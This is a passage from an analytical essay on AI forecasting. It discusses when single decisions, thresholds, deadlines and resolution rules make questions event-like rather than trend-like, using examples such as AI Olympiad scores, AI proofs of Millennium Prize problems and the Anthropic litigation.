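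The judges' questions at an earlier hearing had already suggested this split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, while Henderson strongly criticized the designation.

A hearing can make the outcome easier to predict and also make one judge's vote matter more, as an example with invented probabilities shows. If each of the three judges is equally likely to vote either way, and the votes are independent, the government has a 50% chance of winning. That chance is 75% if Katsas votes for the government and 25% if he votes against it, a gap of 50 points. Suppose that after the hearing, Katsas and Rao each have a 90% chance of voting for the government and Henderson has a 10% chance. The government's chance of winning rises to 83%. The gap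 for Katsas's vote also rises, to 82 points, because Rao and Henderson will probably vote on opposite sides. The gap for Henderson's vote falls to 18 points.

The appeals panel's ruling settled a question about the panel but not the larger dispute. Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in the California case in August, and her decision was still in effect when the panel ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still going on in mid-November, according to Krumins's (2026) case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

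Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A question about Anthropic's legal status a year from now therefore depends on several more decisions, and the panel's vote explains less of its variance. To turn the three reversals into a base rate, a forecaster would also need to count the similar rulings that the full court let stand.

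A rumor can set off a discovery, as happened with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. This Millennium Prize Problem asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the rumors and the unusual ability of a new internal model led the company to try the model on all the open prize problems and a few others.

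After about 50 hours, nearly 100 AI agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. They took another 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check. OpenAI executives told reporters that the work cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

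The rumor was partly wrong. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem but not the full Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the motive was curiosity about whether the company's own models "could do it too".

The decision to start was therefore important, but it may have been less pivotal than this account suggests. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster thinks that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and that the rumors changed its approach. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. The later decision to move agents from other problems also mattered, as did the Euler result that prompted it.

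### When many routes lead to the same outcome

A decision can look pivotal just because it came first. If it had gone the other way, something else might have produced the same result a little later. This is a serious objection to the marker, because history is full of accidents, and a forecaster who treated each one as decisive would think almost nothing was predictable.

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem describes an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, explains this by imagining histories that start from slightly different points. Small accidents matter if these histories spread apart, but have little effect on the final result if the histories come together again. Either can happen under fixed laws, so neither pattern requires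 the world to be random.

The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 is a standard test case. If he had survived, Europe might have avoided the First World War, or another crisis might have started it. Jones and Olken's finding about new wars fits the second view, but it is weak evidence about 1914 because their data cover national leaders and the archduke was only heir to the throne. An article from the American Historical Association distinguishes the claim that the war would have happened anyway from the claim that it might have. A forecaster needs the second kind of claim, with a probability.

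The answer also depends on how you describe the event, a connection Ben-Menahem discusses in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). Even without the assassination, a major European war at some point in the 1910s may have been likely, but a war beginning on July 28, 1914 almost certainly was not.

When several independent routes lead to an outcome, each matters less. If there is only one route and it has a 30% chance of working, the outcome depends entirely on it. With ten such routes, there is a 97% chance that at least one will work. Whether any particular route works then matters only if the other nine fail, which has a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4%.

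The history of science provides some evidence that discoveries can often be reached by more than one route. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that several people normally make the same scientific discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. On this view, the world would still have had calculus if Newton had died young, because Leibniz also discovered it.

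Merton's figures do not show that every discovery is inevitable. Suppose that discoverers find each idea independently, and that the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean μ. The ratio of ideas with two discoverers to ideas with three should then be 3/μ. The actual ratio is 179/51, or 3.5, which makes μ about 0.85. The probability that an idea has no discoverer is then e^(−0.85), or 43%. So even if many discoveries are made simultaneously, everyone could miss many others. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used models of this kind to argue that chance explains much of the pattern.

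If AI makes attempts cheaper, it should raise the average number of discoverers per idea. If that average is three, the chance that nobody finds a particular idea falls to 5%. But ten thousand agents running the same model may all have the same blind spot, so they don't count as ten thousand independent discoverers.

The routes to Navier–Stokes were not fully independent either. Kahn (2026), *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had made rapid progress since mid-August and had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the problem, so it is plausible that a full solution would have come without OpenAI. However, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered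 its techniques in a 2021 dissertation, when most of the field relied on computer simulations. If that earlier work was the hard part, Martínez-Zoroa's choice of method as a doctoral student may have been the more pivotal decision.

Whether something will happen is therefore a different question from when it will happen or who will do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone except OpenAI had a 10% chance each month of solving Navier–Stokes, and that OpenAI had a 60% chance of solving it almost immediately.

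| Time allowed | Chance of a proof without OpenAI's effort | Chance with it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 64% | 54 points |
| 1 year | 72% | 89% | 17 points |
| 3 years | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

OpenAI's decision could flip the answer to a question about the next month but would barely affect one about the next three years. If the question is instead whether OpenAI will be the first to find a proof, and it could succeed only through this effort, the decision changes the probability by about 60 percentage points, however long the forecasting period is.

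Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The veto decided whether SB 1047 would become law, but it had much less effect on whether California would have any law on advanced AI safety by the end of 2025. It still affected what that law contained, since SB 53 left out some of SB 1047's stronger requirements.

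In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish hard calls from easy calls. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after someone drops it into hot water, but it is easy to predict that the ice will melt. Similarly, a beginner can expect to lose to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the date of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a hard call. They consider it an easy call that building it with anything like current methods would kill everyone, because they think many different routes lead to that outcome.

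The distinction is sound, but it doesn't establish that the prediction about superintelligence is an easy call. We can predict the ice from well-tested physics and the chess game from a long record of results. Nobody has a comparable theory or record for superintelligence, so the prediction depends on an argument that nearly all the routes lead to disaster. Critics dispute this argument, and many of them expect developers to find and fix dangerous behavior as systems improve. The prediction also applies only if someone builds superintelligence, and whether anyone does so by a given date could still depend on what a few governments and companies decide.

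## Does the answer hinge on a sharp threshold?

Many AI forecasting questions are about whether a smoothly changing quantity will pass a certain level, such as 3% of US electricity. A grid operator would hardly notice the difference between 2.9% and 3.1%, but it changes the answer from "no" to "yes". A cutoff can make the answer very uncertain even when the quantity is fairly predictable. The closer the cutoff is to the forecast, relative to the forecast's spread, the more uncertain the answer is.

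### Measuring the distance

Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a quantity follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread s, and the answer is "yes" if the quantity reaches a cutoff k. Then

P(yes) = Φ((μ − k)/s)

The fraction is the number of spreads by which the forecast exceeds the cutoff, and Φ turns it into a probability. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

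For example, a forecaster might expect an AI model to score 60 on a test, with a spread of 8 points. The table gives the chance of reaching each of three cutoffs and how that chance changes if the forecaster raises the expected score to 64.

| Cutoff | Distance from 60 | Chance if expected score is 60 | Chance if expected score is 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 2 spreads below | 98% | 99% |
| 60 | none | 50% | 69% |
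| 76 | 2 spreads above | 2% | 7% |

The forecaster is equally uncertain about the score in every row, but can be nearly sure of the answer when the cutoff is 44 or 76. A threshold makes a question hard only when it lies near the expected value. As a rule of thumb, a cutoff within half a spread of the forecast is a serious problem, because the probability is then between 31% and 69%. A cutoff more than two spreads away causes little difficulty.

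This test depends on an accurate estimate of the spread. If the forecaster wrongly gives a spread of 4 instead of 8, the cutoff of 76 appears to be four spreads away instead of two, and the estimated probability of reaching it falls from 2% to 0.003%. Distant cutoffs also become fewer spreads away as the forecast looks further ahead, because the spread grows. If the expected score stays at 60 but the spread grows from 8 points after one year to 18 after five, as it would in a random walk, the chance of reaching 76 rises to 19%.

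A nearby cutoff makes a question hard, but doesn't by itself make it event-like. Suppose a total is the sum of 100 equal and independent contributors, and the cutoff is exactly at the expected total. The answer is equally likely to be yes or no, yet each contributor explains only about 0.6% of the variance in the answer, far below the level at which a single decision would count as pivotal. If the total then falls just short, almost any contributor could have changed the answer, so people looking back will find plenty of decisions that seem to have settled it.

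### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. Whether AI would win a gold medal became a popular forecasting question, and two years in a row the answer depended on a single point.

Two Google DeepMind systems together solved four problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 28, one point below the gold cutoff of 29, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A year later, a version of the company's Gemini model scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff that year. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the result with a statement from the IMO's president. OpenAI's model also scored 35, but OpenAI had not entered the contest and ran its own evaluation, according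 to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

In 2026 the cutoff returned to 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and this time AI cleared it easily. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote solved all six problems. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 students achieved one, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

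| Year | Best AI score | Gold cutoff | Margin | Gold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | 29 | −1 | No |
| 2025 | 35 | 35 | 0 | Yes |
| 2026 | 42 | 29 | +13 | Yes |

The score rose by one problem each year. The even increase is partly luck, since the systems and the problems were different each time, but the scores still describe the progress better than the last column does.

The cutoff was also not fixed in advance. Joseph Myers, one of the two mathematicians who graded Google DeepMind's 2024 solutions, explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026) that the contest's Jury votes on the medal boundaries after the students' papers have been scored. No more than half the contestants may receive medals unless two-thirds of the Jury agree, and gold, silver and bronze medals should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Since 2015 the Jury has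 voted using charts that show the number of medals under each option but hide the scores, so that members can't easily favor their own students.

In the table on the IMO's *Results* page, the resulting gold cutoffs range from 24 to 34 over the ten contests before 2025, with a mean of 29.2 and a standard deviation of 3.3. Google DeepMind's score of 28 would have won gold in three of the nine contests before 2024, although those contests had different problems. A score of 35 has been enough for gold every year since 1996.

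In 2025, 46 of the 72 gold medalists scored exactly 35. A cutoff of 36 would have left only 26 golds, further from the target of about 53, so the Jury had a good reason to choose 35. The Jury does not always choose the option closest to the target ratio. In 2015 it awarded 39 golds, while several of the formulas Myers tested would have given 54.

A forecaster can allow for a moving cutoff by forecasting the margin instead of the score. If the cutoff has its own spread, c, and its correlation with the AI's score is r, then

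spread of the margin = √(s² + c² − 2rsc)

With an s of 5 points and a c of 3.3, the margin has a spread of 6.0 points if the two are uncorrelated and 4.0 if their correlation r is 0.6. A positive correlation is likely, because easy problems help both students and machines. In the 2025 contest, for example, five of the six problems were of easy or medium difficulty according to ratings by a coach of the US team, which happened in only one other year since 2000 (Epoch AI, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, 2025).

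Another reason the bell curve fits poorly here is that contestants usually either prove a result or don't, so scores cluster at multiples of seven. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of solving each of the five easier problems and a 5% chance of solving the hardest. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the chances are independent and that the system never earns partial credit.

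| Gold cutoff | Problems needed | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 28 | 4 | 92% |
| 29 to 35 | 5 | 61% |
| 36 to 42 | 6 | 3% |

Raising the cutoff from 28 to 29 lowers the system's chance of reaching it by 31 percentage points, but raising it from 29 to 35 has no effect. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would give a 72% chance for a cutoff of 29 and 26% for a cutoff of 35. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems were one point short, but without partial credit they needed to solve another whole problem. For a quantity that moves in steps, a forecaster should check which step the cutoff falls on.

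Observers also learned less from AI crossing the gold-medal threshold than the headlines implied. Epoch AI argues that the five problems the 2025 models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems, which missed gold, had solved a harder problem than any of those five. The newer models were more reliable, however, since each had only one submission and wrote five long proofs without logical gaps. They also worked in ordinary language, while in 2024 people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

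The IMO gold cutoff is now too low to be informative for the leading models, but it still matters for cheaper ones. The coding-tool company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the cutoff, for 12 cents (*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*).

### Did AI abilities appear suddenly?

All-or-nothing marking was also central to an earlier dispute about whether larger language models gain abilities without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected many tasks on which models did about as well as guessing up to a certain size, then improved sharply.

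Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that apparent jumps in ability often came from how answers were scored. For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance per digit | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
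| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On arithmetic problems, a model's accuracy per digit can improve steadily while its share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic, these jumps largely disappeared once they gave partial credit for close answers. With more test questions, they could also detect small but real ability in the weaker models. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

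Wei replied that people often need the exact answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the improvement is still predictable, because a forecaster who tracks accuracy per digit can calculate when whole answers will start to be correct. The calculation does magnify errors, though. If the true accuracy per digit is 93% instead of 90%, the share of correct ten-digit answers is 48% instead of 35%.

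Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their overall error at predicting text fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined a further difficulty, which arises in multiple-choice tests, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, so a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the specific wrong options will change, as well as that of the correct one.

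Later work suggests that performance on particular tasks is harder to predict than the mirage argument alone implies. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance followed a predictable curve in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setup could change the curve completely. The 2026 study *Prescriptive Scaling* had more success predicting the best scores attainable with a given amount of training computation, by tracking high percentiles of models' scores. The best attainable scores stayed mostly stable across generations of models, except in mathematics, where they kept rising.

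In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some runs learning the skill and others failing. The chance of success changed gradually as the models got larger, but this could look like a sudden jump to anyone who saw only one run at each size.

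The distance test is unreliable when outcomes fall into two separate groups. Suppose a training run has a 30% chance of producing a model that scores 90 and a 70% chance of producing one that scores 10. The expected score is 34 and the spread is 37. The formula gives a 65% chance of reaching a cutoff of 20 and an 11% chance of reaching 80, but the true chance is 30% in both cases. The question is event-like for any cutoff between 10 and 90, because the uncertainty comes from whether the run succeeds.

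### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Someone who can forecast whether a threshold will be crossed may still know little about how much damage the crossing will do. Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, made this argument in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A bet on a yes-or-no question pays a fixed amount however extreme the event is, but what most people stand to gain or lose depends on its size. A homeowner, for example, needs to know how high the flood will be as well as whether the river will burst its banks.

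The probability of "yes" and the expected loss can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a question asks whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause at least $1 billion of damage next year. In one world, there is a 5% chance of such an attack, and it would always cost $1.2 billion, so the expected loss is $60 million. In another, the chance is only 4%, but one in ten attacks would cost $100 billion and the rest $1.2 billion. "Yes" is less likely there, but the expected loss is about $440 million, roughly seven times as much. A good Brier score on the question would not show that a forecaster could tell these worlds apart.

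This is a serious limit on what forecasting tournaments can show, but question writers can reduce it by asking about several cutoffs. For a quantity that can't be negative, the expected value equals the area under the curve of P(quantity > k) from k = 0 upward, so it could be calculated from forecasts on enough yes-or-no questions. But forecasts for the highest cutoffs are hard to test. In the second world, 90% of the expected loss comes from an outcome with a 0.4% chance, and tournaments seldom have enough cases to test probabilities that small. LEAP's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles would all be zero in both worlds. Taleb and Tetlock's point matters much less for a bounded quantity such as an Olympiad score, which cannot exceed 42.

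### Thresholds that exist outside the question

The cutoff in a forecasting question usually has no effect on the quantity being forecast. If a forecasting panel asks whether AI will use more than 3% of US electricity, companies won't build fewer data centers to stay below that number. A forecaster who finds the cutoff awkward can forecast the percentage directly and lose nothing important.

Other thresholds have consequences that give developers near them a reason to stay below. California's SB 53 applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose a forecaster gives a company's next model a 60% chance of exceeding the computing limit, including a 20% chance of exceeding it only slightly. If the company would scale back any model that was going to slightly exceed the limit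 so that it stayed under, the true chance is 40%. A smooth bell curve won't reflect this bunching of outcomes just below the limit.

Crossing a threshold can also change what happens next. In Granovetter's model of a riot, for example, one more rioter can be enough to make another person join. The forecaster then needs to predict the crossing even if the question is about a later outcome, such as whether a developer will have to publish a safety plan.

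The Olympiad cutoff was real for the students, whose medals depended on it, but for AI it was only a borrowed measure of skill. In the US Senate, when a bill needs 60 votes and has 59, everyone involved is watching the threshold. Supporters may offer a concession to win over one more senator, or Senate leaders may decide not to hold a vote. A forecaster who treats the vote count as a bell curve centered on 59 will miss both possibilities, and should instead ask which senator might switch and what that senator wants.

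## How do deadlines and resolution rules change the kind of question?

Question writers set a deadline and specify who will judge the answer, in addition to choosing any cutoff. Both choices can change what the answer depends on, so "trend-like" and "event-like" describe a question as worded, rather than its subject. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how much wording can matter. AI has solved two of the problems since LEAP asked, but the right answer for the earliest deadline is still unclear.

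### How a superforecaster reached 2%

LEAP asked in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median probability for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, the median expert gave 60%. Mayland, a coauthor of the LEAP paper, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

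Mayland reached 2% by reading the prize rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI). He took "solved" to mean that CMI had accepted a solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. To meet the 2027 deadline, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025, only months after LEAP asked. The Poincaré conjecture was the only problem solved before 2026, and Mayland noted that CMI took seven years after the proof's publication to announce that it had met the conditions.

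The later deadlines left time for this process, so Mayland's forecasts for them depended more on AI. The biggest influence was the January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, that a solution was perhaps a year and a half away. Mayland therefore had to judge how far to trust one executive. Hassabis's timing was nearly right, although OpenAI reached a solution first.

Mayland rejected a base rate of one solution in 25 years because the problems are about a century old on average. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, and P versus NP dates from 1971. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The table shows the chance that anyone would solve at least one problem between mid-2025 and each deadline.

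| Assumed rate | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| One solution in 25 years | 20% | 47% |
| One solution in 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The first rate happens to match the panel's median for 2030, but both rates come from a period when AI could contribute almost nothing. Mayland considered AI's scores on mathematics tests as another reference class but said he didn't know how relevant they were, since the prize problems take intense thought over very long periods. He also tried not to assume that problems that are hard for people are also hard for machines.

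### What counts as a solution

LEAP's criteria are looser than Mayland describes. Murphy and colleagues print the text, which calls for "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found" by AI or by people who testify to substantial AI assistance. Assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five expert mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. If there are no credible reports, the answer is no. The criteria do not mention a prize, a journal or a two-year wait.

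The background information LEAP gave its panelists also favors a looser reading. It dates the solution of the Poincaré conjecture to 2002, when Grigori Perelman posted a proof online, rather than to CMI's announcement years later. But a stricter reading has support too, because LEAP names CMI as a body that resolves the question, and the prize rules are CMI's official procedure for judging solutions.

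The difference became important in 2026, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on September 8 and Alpöge announced the Riemann proof on November 20, both checked by computer. About a year earlier, the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059.

The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) has responded to both announcements without accepting either solution under its rules. CMI's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on September 11, describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the announcement that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance. A lenient judge could count this as a credible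 report by CMI that a solution exists, but a stricter one could object that CMI was describing Alpöge's announcement rather than giving its own verdict.

| Deadline | CMI must complete its prize process | CMI must only report a solution |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | No, unless CMI changes its rules | Yes if the December statement counts; otherwise still open |
| End of 2030 | Open | Very likely yes |
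| End of 2040 | Likely yes | Almost certainly yes |

The left-hand column follows from the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022). The two-year wait starts when a proof is published in a "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the wait would last until September 2028. The 2030 deadline can be met only if a journal publishes one of the two proofs by the end of 2028. The institute must then find that mathematicians generally accept the proof, and appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. The committee only has to report "within a reasonable time".

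A seven-year gap like the one for the Poincaré conjecture would extend past the 2030 deadline, but that is a single case, and CMI has since rewritten its rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the two proofs has a 40% chance of succeeding by the end of 2030. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If the same obstacle would hold up both, the chance is only 40%.

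One such obstacle could be that mathematicians don't yet understand the proofs. CMI said in its December statement that acceptance "flows from understanding". *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians found the Navier–Stokes solution uninformative. The Association for Human Mathematics, a critical group, argues in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody can reasonably claim to understand that proof either, and doubts that any mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The computer check is a good answer to that doubt, but it doesn't explain why the proof works.

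Under Mayland's reading, the 2030 question now depends mostly on how quickly editors, referees and CMI work. Under the looser reading, the 2027 question depends largely on how the Forecasting Research Institute interprets a few sentences. Mayland's 2% forecast will get a nearly perfect Brier score if the answer for 2027 is no, and close to the worst possible score if it is yes.

The choice of reading is itself a pivotal decision. Suppose a forecaster thinks the looser reading has a 30% chance of prevailing, and that the 2027 answer has a 90% chance of being yes under that reading and a 0.5% chance under Mayland's. The overall forecast is then 27%, and the choice of reading explains about 85% of the variance in the answer, so learning more about AI or mathematics would hardly help this forecaster.

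### Short and long deadlines

A deadline is a threshold on the calendar, and a delay matters most when the expected date is close to it. Suppose a forecaster expects CMI to accept a solution at the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of one year. The chance of meeting a deadline at the end of 2030 is 50%, and news that a referee needs another six months lowers it to 31%. For a deadline at the end of 2033, the same news lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

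A longer deadline also allows more ways to reach the same answer. By 2040, CMI could accept the Navier–Stokes proof, the Riemann proof, or an AI solution to one of the four remaining problems. Any one of these would be enough, so a single referee or committee is unlikely to decide the answer.

An event that will probably happen eventually is easiest to forecast when the deadline is very near or very distant, and hardest in between. If Mayland's three probabilities were correct, the unavoidable part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), would be 0.02 for 2027, 0.24 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040.

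For questions about a quantity, a longer period mainly adds uncertainty, because the trend has more time to change. In the random-walk example with six yearly changes and yearly shocks of half a doubling, the typical error is a factor of 1.5 after one year, 2.9 after five and 12 after fifteen. Even these figures assume that the average growth rate stays the same. LEAP's median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. The 2030 forecast can rely heavily on data centers that companies are already planning, while the 2040 forecast depends more on whether AI keeps growing and on inventions or laws that nobody can yet describe.

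### Questions that can end early

The answer to LEAP's question could become yes on any day that CMI reports a solution, but it can become no only when the deadline passes. This asymmetry may also affect forecasts. A question about who will win a scheduled election doesn't have it.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, tested whether this difference affects people's forecasts. They sorted by hand all 2,005 yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus data they obtained in August 2024. For 775 questions, the answer would come on a scheduled date. Another 798 could resolve yes at any time before the deadline but could resolve no only at the deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. Hoga and Lehmann then examined the calibration of 202 forecasters, each of whom had made at least 80 predictions of each type.

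The forecasters were well calibrated on fixed-date questions, but their forecasts on variable-date questions were too high. When they gave a 25% chance, the event happened 23% of the time on fixed-date questions and 17% of the time on variable-date ones. For events that happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% if the date was fixed and 79% if it was variable.

Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to impatience. Metaculus awards points once the answer is known, so a forecaster who gives a high probability can be proved right early, but will only be proved wrong at the deadline. In their model, someone who values early rewards more does best by reporting

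reported odds = honest odds × (1 + rq)

Here r is the extra value of an early reward (0.2 if it is worth 20% more), and q is the share of yes outcomes that come early. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% has odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. If r is 0.2 and every yes would come early, the reported odds become 0.51, a probability of 34%.

The two sets of questions differed in other ways too. Elections accounted for 25% of the fixed-date predictions and less than 3% of the variable-date ones. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the predictions to balance the topics, and compared each forecaster's results on the two types of question. The gap hardly changed. It also remained when they used only each person's first forecast on a question, so it can't come mainly from people forgetting to lower their forecasts as time passes.

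A general tendency to expect dramatic events too soon would produce the same gap without any impatience, and is harder to rule out. Hoga and Lehmann's best evidence against this explanation comes from 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. Forecasts on these were too low on average, as we would expect from impatient forecasters. But the pattern was less clear, and most of the questions were about sports and other competitions.

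Impatience also seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, so some other bias was probably at work as well. For an honest 70% to become a reported 79%, r would have to be about 0.6, which means valuing an early reward 60% more than a late one. Half of the forecasts had horizons under 118 days, and few people are that impatient over a few months.

The study does not directly compare trend-like with event-like questions. An election has a fixed date but can depend on one candidate's mistake, while a question about whether solar capacity will pass a certain level before 2030 has a variable date but may follow a steady trend. The study also measures whether probabilities were too high or too low, not which type of question was harder. Only 2% of the fixed-date predictions and 3% of the variable-date ones were about AI. The study still gives forecasters a reason to check whether their probability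 for "before 2030" is too high, especially if they would enjoy being proved right early.

### Is the distinction arbitrary?

Whether a question is trend-like or event-like depends on both its wording and the world. Changing a few words can turn an event-like question into a trend-like one, and a subject such as "AI and mathematics" is neither in itself. But once the wording is fixed, what the answer depends on is a matter of fact. The wording determines which real uncertainties count. For example, CMI's referees could be slow whether or not anyone asks about them, but their speed affects the answers to only some questions.

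Metaculus users have also answered differently worded questions about AI and the Millennium problems. isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) is about who solves the next problem, and in November 2025 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is about when an AI working independently will solve a problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Before the 2026 proofs, the median answer was December 2035. The two forecasts are compatible because AI could be the first to solve a problem years before a journal publishes the result.

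These questions are all fairly event-like. A wider range of wordings can change the kind of question as well as the forecast:

| Question about AI and unsolved mathematics | What the answer mainly depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| What share of 400 listed problems will AI have solved by the end of 2030? | Many separate attempts, and AI's overall rate of progress | Trend-like, if someone has kept count for several years |
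| Will AI settle P versus NP by the end of 2027? | One discovery | Event-like |
| Will CMI award a prize for the Riemann proof by the end of 2030? | Decisions by editors, referees and CMI | Event-like |

In the first question, solving one more problem changes the share solved by only a quarter of a percentage point. If each problem independently had a 30% chance of being solved, the share would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A correlation of 0.1 between problems would raise this to about 15 points, so the main uncertainty is the overall rate of progress, which past counts can help estimate.

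Past counts are much less useful for forecasting P versus NP, which could be far harder than anything on the list. They are almost irrelevant to the third question, because the proof already exists. A forecaster instead needs to know how CMI makes decisions, which is difficult because, under its rules, CMI keeps its deliberations confidential and will not explain its decisions to the people whose solutions it evaluates.

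The distinction is partly a convention. As a rule of thumb, a question counts as event-like if one decision explains more than half of the variance, but the cutoff could reasonably be 40% or 60%. Changing it would affect questions near the boundary, but no sensible cutoff would put the question about the share of 400 problems in the same category as the one about P versus NP.

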